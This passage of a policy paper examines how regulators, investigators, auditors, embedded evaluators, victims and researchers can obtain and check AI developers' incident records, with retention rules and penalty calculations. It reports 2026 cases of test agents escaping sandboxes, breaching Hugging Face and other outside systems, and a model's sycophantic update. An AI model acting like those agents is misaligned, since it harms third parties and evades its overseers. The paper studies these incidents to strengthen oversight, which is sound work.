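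The weakness of this approach is that it protects the company less, and the company decides how much its staff write down. If a regulator can use a frank review to fine a developer, managers may ask for a less frank one. Limiting the use of opinions in fines as well as lawsuits would help, but it would also make some violations harder to prove. A duty to record the cause of every escape would at least prevent managers from skipping the review altogether.

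There is still a case for keeping some documents confidential. Developers might tell one another about near misses through an outside body, as hospitals do, if neither regulators nor plaintiffs could demand those messages. Outsiders would lose little as long as they could still get the original logs, the required incident record and its explanation of the cause from the developer.

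## Record-keeping, proof of completeness and penalties

A right to see original logs and incident records is of little use if the developer never made the records, no longer has them, or withholds some without saying so. An engineer may never write down why she closed an alert, or an automatic process may delete a log after a month. A company may also send a regulator forty of its forty-one documents, and a regulator who doesn't know about the missing one has no reason to ask for it.

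### What to keep about an AI agent

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the authors started with the possible causes of an incident and worked out which records would let an investigator test each one. They want developers to keep four kinds:

- **Activity logs**: everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including instructions, web pages, written reasoning and actions, with times and identifiers.
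- **System version**: the exact model and settings, with documentation of how the developer trained and tested it.
- **Change logs**: what the developer altered in the training data, training methods or surrounding software for each new version.
- **Tool records**: what the agent tried to do with each tool, what it got back, how it gained access and what errors occurred.

Some failures can't be understood without change logs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. An outsider with only the chat logs could have seen the flattery but could not have tested that explanation.

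Investigators may also need to reproduce an incident, which requires the same model version in the same software environment. If a developer keeps the log of a suspicious test but deletes the model, nobody can repeat the test to see whether the software crashes again.

Software can produce most of these records automatically, but not a record of why a person decided that an alert was harmless. The list by Ezell and colleagues mainly concerns what the AI system did, so a law would need a separate duty to write down the reasons for such decisions. One or two sentences would usually be enough, as with the medical device rule on complaints that a manufacturer chooses not to investigate.

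### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store complete logs for a default period, and keep them longer if someone needs to investigate. They also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases from a user's account. They point to Anthropic as an example to follow. At the time, it stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

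A thirty-day retention period would have been too short for the incidents of 2026. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and the evidence would have been gone by the end of June, about three weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's role in the RubyGems uploads, also in May, became public only in September. METR's access to transcripts shows that OpenAI kept a good deal of its material, but no AI law had clearly required it to keep the raw logs.

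The EU's Code of Practice sets longer periods, mostly for documents that describe a model or an incident. Signatories must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to METR. They must keep detailed records of how they manage safety and risk for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They also keep old versions of each model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

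A period that runs from a model's launch never starts if the model isn't launched, as with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The five-year rule could still apply, but only if the breach counts as a serious incident.

American AI laws contain few retention requirements. Illinois will require developers to keep the full version of each yearly audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and LawAI has proposed a five-year retention rule for evidence in California. Otherwise, developers mostly face the ordinary duty to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Until then, they may usually delete records on a schedule. Robinson notes that if they lose electronic evidence after that point, the most serious sanctions under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require proof that they meant to deprive the other side of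 it. Forgetting to switch off automatic deletion would rarely meet that test.

### The order to keep Grok's documents

A regulator that suspects a problem can sometimes order a company to keep its records before deciding which ones to request. On January 8, 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about its built-in chatbot, Grok, until the end of the year. Users had got Grok to undress women and children in photographs. "Keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them, because we have doubts," Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, as quoted in GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

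The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. The order extended one from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU orders Musk's Grok AI to keep data after nudes outcry* (2026). Regnier said the new order did not open a formal investigation. The Commission opened one 18 days later, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The order therefore protected the records at a risky time, when X knew the regulator was interested but had not yet received detailed questions.

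The order covered documents by subject, regardless of which team at X held them. But it could not recover anything X had already deleted, and it did not by itself give the Commission any documents. The investigation was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The order will lapse four weeks after that date unless the Commission extends it.

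Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which the AI Office uses to get information from developers, do not mention preservation orders. The AI Office can request a particular ticket or set of minutes, but it has no equally clear power to make a developer keep everything about a model while officials work out what they need. An AI access law should include that power and let officials use it within a day or two of hearing about an incident.

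### Brokers who texted on their own phones

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has probably done more than any other agency to punish companies simply for failing to keep records. Its Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep their business communications for three years. The rule long required firms to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 firms have had the option of a system that records every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an inspector can reconstruct the original. A firm must also arrange for a senior executive or an outside company to give the SEC the records if the firm itself fails to.

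The newer option would suit AI developers, whose staff constantly edit and rerun tests. If an engineer deleted the log of a failed run, the system would still show who deleted it and when.

Bankers got around the rule by texting about work on their personal phones. In December 2021 JPMorgan's broker-dealer admitted that its staff, including supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule, had done this for years. The bank paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the derivatives regulator. The SEC also found that the firm had often answered subpoenas in other investigations without searching those phones, so investigators may have received incomplete evidence. In September 2022 sixteen more firms agreed to pay the SEC over $1.1 billion, and by late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

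Failing to keep the messages was itself a violation, so the SEC did not have to prove that the missing ones concealed anything. An AI law needs the same rule, because a regulator can hardly prove what a deleted message contained.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticized the campaign in 2024. They argued that even firms that tried hard to comply were falling short, and urged the agency to rethink its approach. They had a point, since no large firm can check every employee's phone. By then the SEC had begun to reward firms that reported their own violations, and one of them, the investment bank Qatalyst, paid no penalty. That seems a sensible way to treat a developer that finds and reports a gap in its own logs. The broker-dealer rule does little about phone calls, so on its own it would not stop staff from keeping bad news out of writing.

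### Keeping users' chats

Longer retention is harder to defend when the logs contain what customers typed. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users expected deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it.

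By May, Wang had concluded that OpenAI would not commit to preserving the data without a court order. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (OpenAI, 2025), the company called the publishers' demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. The order did not affect OpenAI's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their data.

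OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides then agreed to end the duty as of September 26, 2025, about four and a half months after it began. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also preserve new output from accounts linked to websites that the publishers named. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open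 the stored data.

In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, claiming that OpenAI had hidden evidence and misrepresented its ability to search its training data and logs, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They also accused it of destroying millions of chat histories. Crane-Newman reported in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that the motion relied on an OpenAI employee's April testimony, but that his admissions were blacked out in the public version. Her newspaper, the New York Daily News, is one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the allegations false, and in August it denied violating the preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

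Safety records need not cause as much conflict. When a developer tests its own model, the log usually contains no customer conversations, so there is little privacy reason to delete it after a month. If the model has broken into other people's systems, the log may contain their data and should be stored securely rather than deleted. For customers' use of agents, a law could set a short default retention period and require the developer to keep sessions connected with an alert or incident for longer. Under such a law, nearly all of the chats that Wang's order covered could have been deleted after the default period.

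### How two omissions came to light

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had the video and the car's data, and more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

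Cruise's staff planned to let officials see the dragging on the video. But connection problems probably disrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's early written reports to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

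Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Losing its permits did far more damage to the company. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, though cost and competition also contributed.

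Boeing's omission lasted longer. In November 2016 its chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX told a colleague in an instant message that the plane's new flight-control software was "running rampant" in a simulator, and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing found the messages in early 2019, a few months after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and gave them to the Justice Department that February. The FAA, which had to decide whether the plane was safe, did not receive them until October 17. By then a second 737 MAX had crashed, in Ethiopia, and the two accidents had killed 346 people.

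Nobody at the FAA had noticed that anything was missing. The day after the messages arrived, the agency's head, Steve Dickson, demanded an immediate explanation for the delay. Boeing's chief executive told senators that he had relied on the company's lawyers to give the messages to the appropriate authorities. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the software. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a fine. The charge did not concern the late delivery of the messages. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2022.

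California discovered Cruise's omission because two agencies talked to each other. Prosecutors in the Boeing case had the messages but apparently did not pass them to the FAA. An access law should therefore state that giving a record to one authority does not satisfy a duty to give it to another. It should also let agencies compare what they have received.

### Checking for gaps

A regulator can begin by requiring a senior executive to certify how the company searched for records: which teams, systems and contractors it asked, what search terms it used, and what it knows it has lost or withheld (a privilege log would cover part of this). A bare statement that the response is complete is nearly useless when the company is itself mistaken, as GM was about its ignition switches. Certifying the details of the search also makes a false answer easier to prove. Knowingly lying to a federal agency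 is a crime that carries up to five years in prison, and the Cruise case shows that prosecutors will act on a misleading report.

The regulator can also require a running index of every evaluation and incident. The index is most reliable if the testing software adds and numbers each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result. Runs that stop with an error are then still listed, and a gap in the numbering shows that an entry is missing.

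The list must also cover the right systems. According to Vergnolle, X had published three yearly reports on its platform's risks by the time of the Grok scandal, and none assessed Grok. She argues that the reports had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. Outsiders could notice that omission because Grok was famous. They would be much less likely to notice if an AI developer left out an internal model with no public name.

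To find out whether an index is complete, an inspector should pick raw logs and look for them in the index. Starting from the index and asking for the matching logs proves only that the listed records exist. A small random sample will usually detect large omissions. If a developer had left 5 percent of its runs off the index, a random sample of 100 runs would include at least one missing run more than 99 percent of the time.

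Random samples are poor at finding rare incidents. Robinson reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached outside systems. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. The inspector would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. It makes more sense to search every run with warning signs, such as outside network connections or a sudden stop. Anthropic could do its review only because it still had the logs.

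A victim's or contractor's records give the regulator an account that the developer did not write. Hugging Face noticed its incident, but victims often don't. Robinson reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected its models' activity. A regulator therefore can't rely on victims to come forward, but it can ask them to keep their logs once it knows who they are.

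Contractors may be more useful, because one firm often works for several developers. A regulator could ask Irregular for a list of every run in which an agent reached an outside system, and compare it with what Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each reported. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's model had altered the internal environment of the company it entered. Meta has not confirmed this, but Irregular's files, or that company's, might settle it. Government testers also have records. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its own tests.

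### Employees who report a gap

More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and a phone call from any one of them would have been enough to inform the Department of Motor Vehicles. Staff are also likely to be the only source when nobody wrote anything down.

According to METR, California's SB 53 protects employees in the state who assess or manage AI risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over such risks. It also protects any employee in California who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Developers must give their risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

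These protections leave out a common case. SB 53 might not protect a press officer who tells the state that her managers cut two missed alerts from an announcement, because she doesn't manage AI risks and leaving facts out of a voluntary announcement often breaks no law. An access right would help, because hiding a record that officials had requested would be a violation that any employee could report. The right would probably not help a tester at Irregular in Tel Aviv, since SB 53 protects only employees based in California. The law should cover contractors' staff as well.

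Illinois's new provision on disclosing violations of its AI law doesn't say who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press. An EU directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and the AI Office has an online form for their reports. None of these AI laws pays for information, whereas the SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. Rewards encourage weak claims as well as good ones, but an employee at a frontier developer may be risking shares worth millions of dollars, so protecting her job may not be enough to persuade her to report.

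### DuPont's fine for withheld data

DuPont's case shows that a company may withhold safety findings despite a legal duty to disclose them when the penalty is small. The company used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its own tests found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and showed that it could pass from mother to baby. Later tests found it in local drinking water. DuPont did not report these findings to the EPA, although the Toxic Substances Control Act required it to report substantial risks.

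The EPA learned of this from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying. Bilott obtained DuPont's files through a lawsuit and sent many of them to the agency in 2001. The EPA began its case in 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting that it had broken the law. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. The whole settlement came to around 0.06 percent of DuPont's sales that year, which were about $27 billion.

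The payment also came 24 years after the 1981 tests. At an illustrative 5 percent interest rate, a company could cover a $10.25 million payment due in 24 years by setting aside about $3.2 million today.

### When withholding pays

Maximum penalties vary widely among current AI laws. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to report an incident, publish a required document or follow its own safety framework. Illinois adds a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement or file false information in one.

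Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can do so when the provider intentionally or negligently gives it incomplete or misleading information, and it does not have to show that the model was dangerous. California's SB 53 sets no penalty for refusing to hand over existing records, because it gives the state no right to demand them.

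A simple sum shows why the size matters. Let *B* be what the company gains by withholding a record, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about money will withhold the record if

*B* > *p* × *F*

Suppose that withholding a record saves a developer $5 million, perhaps by avoiding a delay to a release. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer, because it would still come out $4 million ahead even if detection were certain. If the developer has a turnover of $20 billion and faces the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million, withholding the record loses money on average once the chance of detection is above 5/600, or about 0.8 percent.

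| Fine | Chance of detection needed to deter a $5 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation at SB 53's ceiling) | No chance is high enough |
| $10.25 million (DuPont's civil penalty) | Above 49% |
| $60 million (a tenth of the EU maximum in this example) | Above 8.3% |
| $600 million (the EU maximum in this example) | Above 0.8% |

The $60 million row is probably more realistic than the last one, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. Free Malaysia Today reports that in December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act for several breaches, including a failure to give researchers access to public data. That substantial fine shows that the Commission will punish a refusal to open records, but it is far below $600 million.

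This calculation leaves out repeated violations, which could make SB 53 a stronger deterrent. If a developer withheld ten reportable incidents, the maximum fine would rise to $10 million. But if officials had a 10 percent chance of detecting and punishing all the violations together, the developer would need to commit more than 50 before the expected fine exceeded a $5 million gain. Few events meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so 50 violations are hard to imagine. A law can avoid this problem by counting each day a violation continues as a separate violation, as the Toxic Substances Control Act does.

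The calculation also leaves out criminal liability. Under federal law, a person who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the individual bears that penalty, it may deter an executive who would be willing to risk the company's money, although prosecutors have to prove intent.

The sum also excludes lost customers, lawsuits and revoked permits. For Cruise, these mattered much more than its fines of about $2.1 million, and Meta's settlement with the states was far larger than any fine in the state AI laws. But a developer whose product is in high demand might lose few customers, and the state AI laws do not require it to hold a permit that could be revoked.

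The people who decide whether to withhold a record may ignore the company's costs. A manager who expects a bonus for releasing a model on time gains from withholding a bad result, and may have left by the time the company pays. A fine also cannot deter an omission nobody at the company knows about. For those cases, the law has to punish the failure to keep and check the logs, as the SEC did with the brokers' texts.

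## Who may see which records, and under what safeguards

Developers are more likely to hand over records if they know who will read them and what those readers may do with them. The transcript of a sandbox escape can include a working attack, other people's data and clues about how the company trains its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the public summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside experts. An access law needs finer distinctions, because an accident investigator may need every transcript of an event while a victim needs only the parts about their own systems.

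| Reader | What they need | What they could misuse | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Original records on demand | Trade secrets, or evidence for an order nobody can check | Medical device inspections |
| Accident investigator | Everything about one event, including interviews | Candid statements that later feed lawsuits | Transport accident boards |
| Auditor | Files showing whether the company followed its own rules | Inside knowledge that is valuable to other clients | Illinois's SB 315 |
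| Embedded evaluator | Daily access to models, staff and internal tools | The same, on a larger scale | Examiners stationed in large banks |
| Injured party | What happened to them, and when the company knew | Company secrets, as leverage for a settlement | Family briefings and court protective orders |
| Researcher | Comparable data on many events | Personal data and attack methods | Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act |
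| Public | Findings, with an explanation of any cuts | Instructions for an attack | European publication of drug trial reports |

### Regulators

A regulator has a strong claim to original records because it can order a developer to change something. Medical device inspectors, who can read and copy a manufacturer's files, are a good model. The risks are that records could leak and that a regulator could use a record to justify an order without showing anyone the evidence.

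Perez (2026) describes a roughly similar order in *The Law of Stop*. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full service returned only on July 1. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known.

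A developer that remembers this episode may hesitate to send officials a list of its models' weaknesses. Withholding the list would leave officials making the same decisions with less evidence, so it would be better to require written reasons for an order and let the company challenge them in court. Perez himself wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence that a decision to stop an AI system must rest on.

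### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It cannot fine anyone or write safety rules, but it can inspect records related to an accident and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce.

Congress balanced these powers with limits on how the results can be used and published. The board's report can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the board applies this bar only to its conclusions about the cause. Litigants can use its investigators' factual reports, though they have to prove the cause independently. The board also may not publish cockpit voice recordings, only a transcript of the relevant parts. An investigator of AI incidents could treat models' written reasoning in much the same way.

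Companies take part in NTSB investigations because their engineers know the equipment. They may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages, and they may not release information from the investigation without permission. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters non-public details about a 737 MAX that had lost a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) in flight. In response, the board cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information. The NTSB also could not obtain a record of the factory work in which staff had removed the plug, because Boeing could not find one.

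The now dissolved Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, but it got some results when a company cooperated. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach of its systems in which hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got a crucial key, then told the board that it had no evidence for this explanation. It corrected its public account only after the board repeatedly asked about a correction.

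Microsoft had unusually good reasons to cooperate, since the US government was both a major customer and the victim. A developer whose agents have broken into a small foreign company might have less reason to. The NTSB is the better model for AI because it can begin an investigation without the company's cooperation.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach resembled an NTSB inquiry in its technical detail, but the investigators had no legal powers. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

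The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and asked for the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Several other subjects were out of scope:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

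The scope also excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and how the agents further compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR could therefore say much about the agents but very little about OpenAI's decisions. It had published a longer list of questions in July and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported.

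The investigators also found a good way to test whether they had enough evidence. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then roughly 200 more. Later they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could initially trace only three of the 15 messages about attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

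OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts selected with a simple keyword search. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed six more came from agents in the set. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

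OpenAI deserves credit for later providing more data voluntarily. But when METR proposed a broader collection on August 3, OpenAI at first continued with the smaller one because assembling the rest would take too long. An investigator with subpoena power could have insisted on the broader collection.

METR still lacked some evidence at the end. It could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the shared software and erased the messages on an earlier board. For the days in between, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

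OpenAI also had the final say over what METR could publish. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

METR stated at the front of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text said so. This is a useful safeguard because it tells readers whether the cuts matter without revealing what was cut. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and its frankness makes them easier to trust. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future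 invitations.

### Auditors

Auditors check whether a company follows its rules, usually on a fixed schedule and even when nothing has gone wrong. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to supply "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

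The audit covers the developer's published safety framework and related duties. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could reasonably ask for alerts and tickets that show whether staff followed the procedure. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different section, so a developer might refuse to supply records that show only whether it should have reported an incident.

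The developer can make the auditor read files on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits are sensible for attack code, but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor might be unable to show later what it had read. Suppose an incident in 2030 reveals a warning that the 2029 audit did not mention. Without copies or notes, nobody could easily tell whether the auditor had overlooked the warning or the developer had never provided it. The developer could avoid that dispute by keeping a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw.

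State officials will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Yet the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state receives them. Its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of these documents but did not say how.

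### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company while it trains and tests its models. Outside testers have usually examined a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the breach support its argument.

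Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement on September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Amodei had gone further in June, calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. His September proposal could start without legislation, but evaluators relying on a company's promise would have no legal right to stay.

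The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed later that month, is also voluntary. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a reprint of a CNBC report. The article says questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. A company could therefore meet this term with anything from a short annual review to a permanent team.

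On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

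METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. These terms are clearly better than the ones METR accepted at OpenAI in August.

The evaluators cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, normally, the design of the models. Anthropic worries that design details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The exclusion of privileged exchanges could matter more after an incident. If Anthropic investigated an escape through outside counsel, as companies often do after a security breach, the evaluators might be able to see every log but not the only full explanation of what happened.

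Six people may also be too few, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams and a well-tested process. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. METR's difficulty in reading the transcripts of one incident suggests he is right.

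Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to narrow down which records evaluators need to read. The developer makes specific safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report the results publicly. For example, if a developer claimed that no agent could reach the internet from its sandbox, evaluators would know which network logs to read first. But they might miss a danger that the developer had made no claim about, so they still need some time to follow their own suspicions.

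An evaluator may have business ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. It might also not qualify as an auditor in Illinois, depending on how officials interpret "financial interest".

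OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the vague accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

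Employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. An access law could prevent similar disputes by establishing that an employee's answer to an authorised evaluator's question is not a leak.

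### Injured parties

Victims usually need only a small part of the record, but they need it early. Hugging Face would want a list of the agents' actions in its systems and the credentials they used, so that it could check whether the agents had left anything behind. After the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, its users would want to know when OpenAI learned of the access and when it told the government. These dates are unlikely to be trade secrets. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, so an inquiry can ask for the dates on the public's behalf, but it would have trouble enforcing a summons against a company whose staff and files are overseas.

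American air crash investigations provide a precedent for telling victims early. The National Transportation Safety Board must, where practicable, brief passengers' families before it briefs the public, and it must let them attend its hearings. An AI law could similarly require a developer to give each victim a factual account of what its model did to them, and to let an official check that account against the logs.

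A victim who wants more normally has to sue. The California, New York and Illinois laws leave enforcement to each state's attorney general and give victims no right to sue for a violation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law does not expressly rule out private suits, as New York's does, and that it lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Victims elsewhere would probably rely on older claims such as negligence.

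In a lawsuit, the victim could ask the developer for internal documents. Some victims might use them to pressure the developer to settle or to learn about a competitor. Judges already deal with this risk through protective orders, which can restrict the most sensitive documents to the other side's lawyers and experts. But litigants may wait years for a disputed report.

### Researchers

Researchers can look for patterns that no single investigation would show, such as whether escapes become more common as models improve. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge.

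The researcher applies to a national regulator, which sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. This procedure would suit AI records well, because the developer could raise a security problem but could not reject the study on its own.

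This route to internal data opened only in October 2025, so it has a short record. An older part of Article 40 lets researchers ask for data that is already public on a platform, and companies have resisted even that. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for this, and two months earlier it had provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to request such data.

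The newer rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. An AI developer could likewise publish a version of its test index that gives each test's general type and date but not the results.

### The public

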